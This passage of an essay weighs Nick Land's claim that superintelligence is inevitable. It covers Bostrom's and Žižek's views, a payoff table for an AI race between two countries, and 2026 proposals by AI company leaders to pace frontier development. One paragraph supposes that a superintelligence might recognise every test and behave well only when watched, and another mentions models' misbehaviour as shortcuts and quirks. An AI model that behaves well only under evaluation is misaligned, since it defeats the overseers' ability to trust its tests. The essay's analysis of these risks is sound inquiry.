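Both findings are compatible with Bostrom's view that giving a machine particular values is possible but difficult. They support Land's view less, because he predicts that one particular goal will replace others, whereas Lindsey describes values that fail to carry over from one situation to another. A better test of Land's theory would compare the misbehaviour of successive models. His theory would gain support if that misbehaviour increasingly served to make the models themselves more capable, but not if it remained a mixture of shortcuts and quirks.

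Neither finding shows whether a superintelligence would keep human goals. The models in these experiments don't redesign themselves, and researchers can still check whether good behaviour in one test carries over to another. A superintelligence might recognise every test and behave well for the same reason that Bostrom's pi machine cooperates with people.

### Is the outcome inevitable?

A superintelligence can abandon human goals only if somebody builds it. In an essay for Compact, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls accelerationism a form of historical determinism, in which history moves towards a fixed end. He also calls it "far too optimistic", despite its prophecy of human extinction, because he thinks any final goal, even a horrifying one, gives meaning to everything that led up to it. He contrasts this with Freud's death drive, which he interprets as a process that repeatedly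 misses its final point. Capitalism might similarly go from boom to crisis and back without ever reaching a singularity.

Žižek raises the possibility that history has no destination. He doesn't show that this is true, but Land hasn't ruled it out. The possibility is rather awkward for Land, who used the death drive as a model of runaway growth in *Circuitries*.

Land's best arguments that the singularity is inevitable treat it as an arms race, in which each country has a reason to continue for as long as the others do. People have sometimes ended arms races, so this is a weaker kind of inevitability than Land often implies when he writes as if the singularity, like an eclipse, will happen whatever people do.

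The 2008 financial crisis is hard to reconcile with the eclipse view, even on Land's own account. Lê traces Land's turn to neoreaction to this crisis. Land admired what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which failing firms close and release money and workers for better ones. In 2008 and 2009 the American government instead rescued the country's largest banks. According to Lê, Land realised that states could slow capitalism much more than he had thought, and he began to look for a kind of state that wouldn't. His essay *The Dark Enlightenment* describes a "decelerator" that the left has built alongside industrial capitalism, and if it works, people can slow the process.

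Land could reply that the bailouts only delayed the process, and that ten years hardly matter when he dates its start to the Renaissance. But if a superintelligence's goals depend on its builders, ten more years of research into how to instil those goals could decide whether it serves people. The delay is unimportant only if every superintelligence ends up with the same goal, which Land has not shown.

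The bailouts may have saved capitalism rather than slowed it, if Toscano is right that the state is its ultimate guarantor. Either way, a government's decision changed what happened.

### Does whoever slows down lose?

Butler's fictional treatise contains the best argument that the process is inevitable, which is that anyone who stops improving their machines falls behind competitors who keep improving theirs. How well this argument applies to AI depends on how dangerous people think AI is.

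In a simple model, two countries could each build a superintelligence, worth 100 to whichever gets it first. If both go slowly, there is no disaster and each gets 50. If only one races, it gets there first, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that harms both countries equally and leaves no prize. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 15%. The table shows one country's average payoff.

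| | If a disaster costs each country 100 | If it costs each country 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival goes slowly | 80 | 30 |
| It goes slowly and its rival races | −10 | −60 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −47.5 |

If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the rival goes slowly, and 27.5 instead of −10 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race, although both would do better if they both went slowly, which is the situation Butler's treatise describes.

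If a disaster means a loss of 600, a country does better by racing only if its rival is also racing. If the rival goes slowly, the country gets 50 by going slowly too and 30 by racing. Each would be willing to go slowly if it were sure the other would too, so the main obstacle is that neither can check what the other is doing. If the loss were above 850, a country would do better to go slowly even if its rival raced.

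Governments don't know how large the danger really is and may disagree about it. A country that thinks the risk is small will race even if its rival thinks the risk is very large, and the rival may then have to race as well. But the argument that whoever slows down loses holds only for some estimates of the danger.

Countries have agreed to restrict profitable technologies before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was an easier case than superintelligence, because industry could develop substitutes and the chemicals didn't offer any country a path to global dominance.

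### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The countries in the last column of the table lack such tools.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, Amodei outlined legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using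 a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These events partly fit the competitive argument. The heads of rival companies said they wanted to slow down, but they called for rules that would bind everyone. A company that stopped alone could expect to lose customers and staff to the others. But the events don't fit the idea that people leading a race can never want to slow down.

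The proposed wait would set a country back less than the competitive argument suggests, at least if that country has a lead. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and the wait adds three months. A country two generations ahead of a rival that never waited would keep some of its lead for three years. The wait would also give institutions some of the time that Land assumes they won't have.

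*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the economists' term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable, because a safety assessment that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $20 million. Amodei's plan is aimed at the most advanced laboratories, so it might spare small firms while making it harder for any of them to catch up. But a rule that protects established companies can also slow AI development, and if it did, it would count against inevitability whatever its supporters' motives.

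Trump's position shifted during the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In early December Amodei's plan was still a proposal.

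A government that decides not to regulate hasn't shown that it can't, though Land's readers may see the decision as confirmation that politics can't control the process. Trump's condition about China is better evidence for their view, because there a president makes the competitive argument himself. It also implies that he might accept more regulation if China did too.

The claim that nobody can steer AI development would gain support if governments passed strict limits and development continued just as fast because companies moved abroad or hid their work. It would also gain support if the companies that asked for a compulsory wait fought it once it threatened their lead, or if countries signed an agreement and abandoned it the first time it became burdensome.

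The best evidence against the claim would be a law or treaty that made a company and its main rivals postpone training runs they wanted to start and could pay for. One such case could be luck. If the rule held through several generations of models, even when someone could have gained a great deal by breaking it, people would be controlling the process. Land could still say that they had only delayed the inevitable, but he would then have to say how long a delay would prove him wrong.
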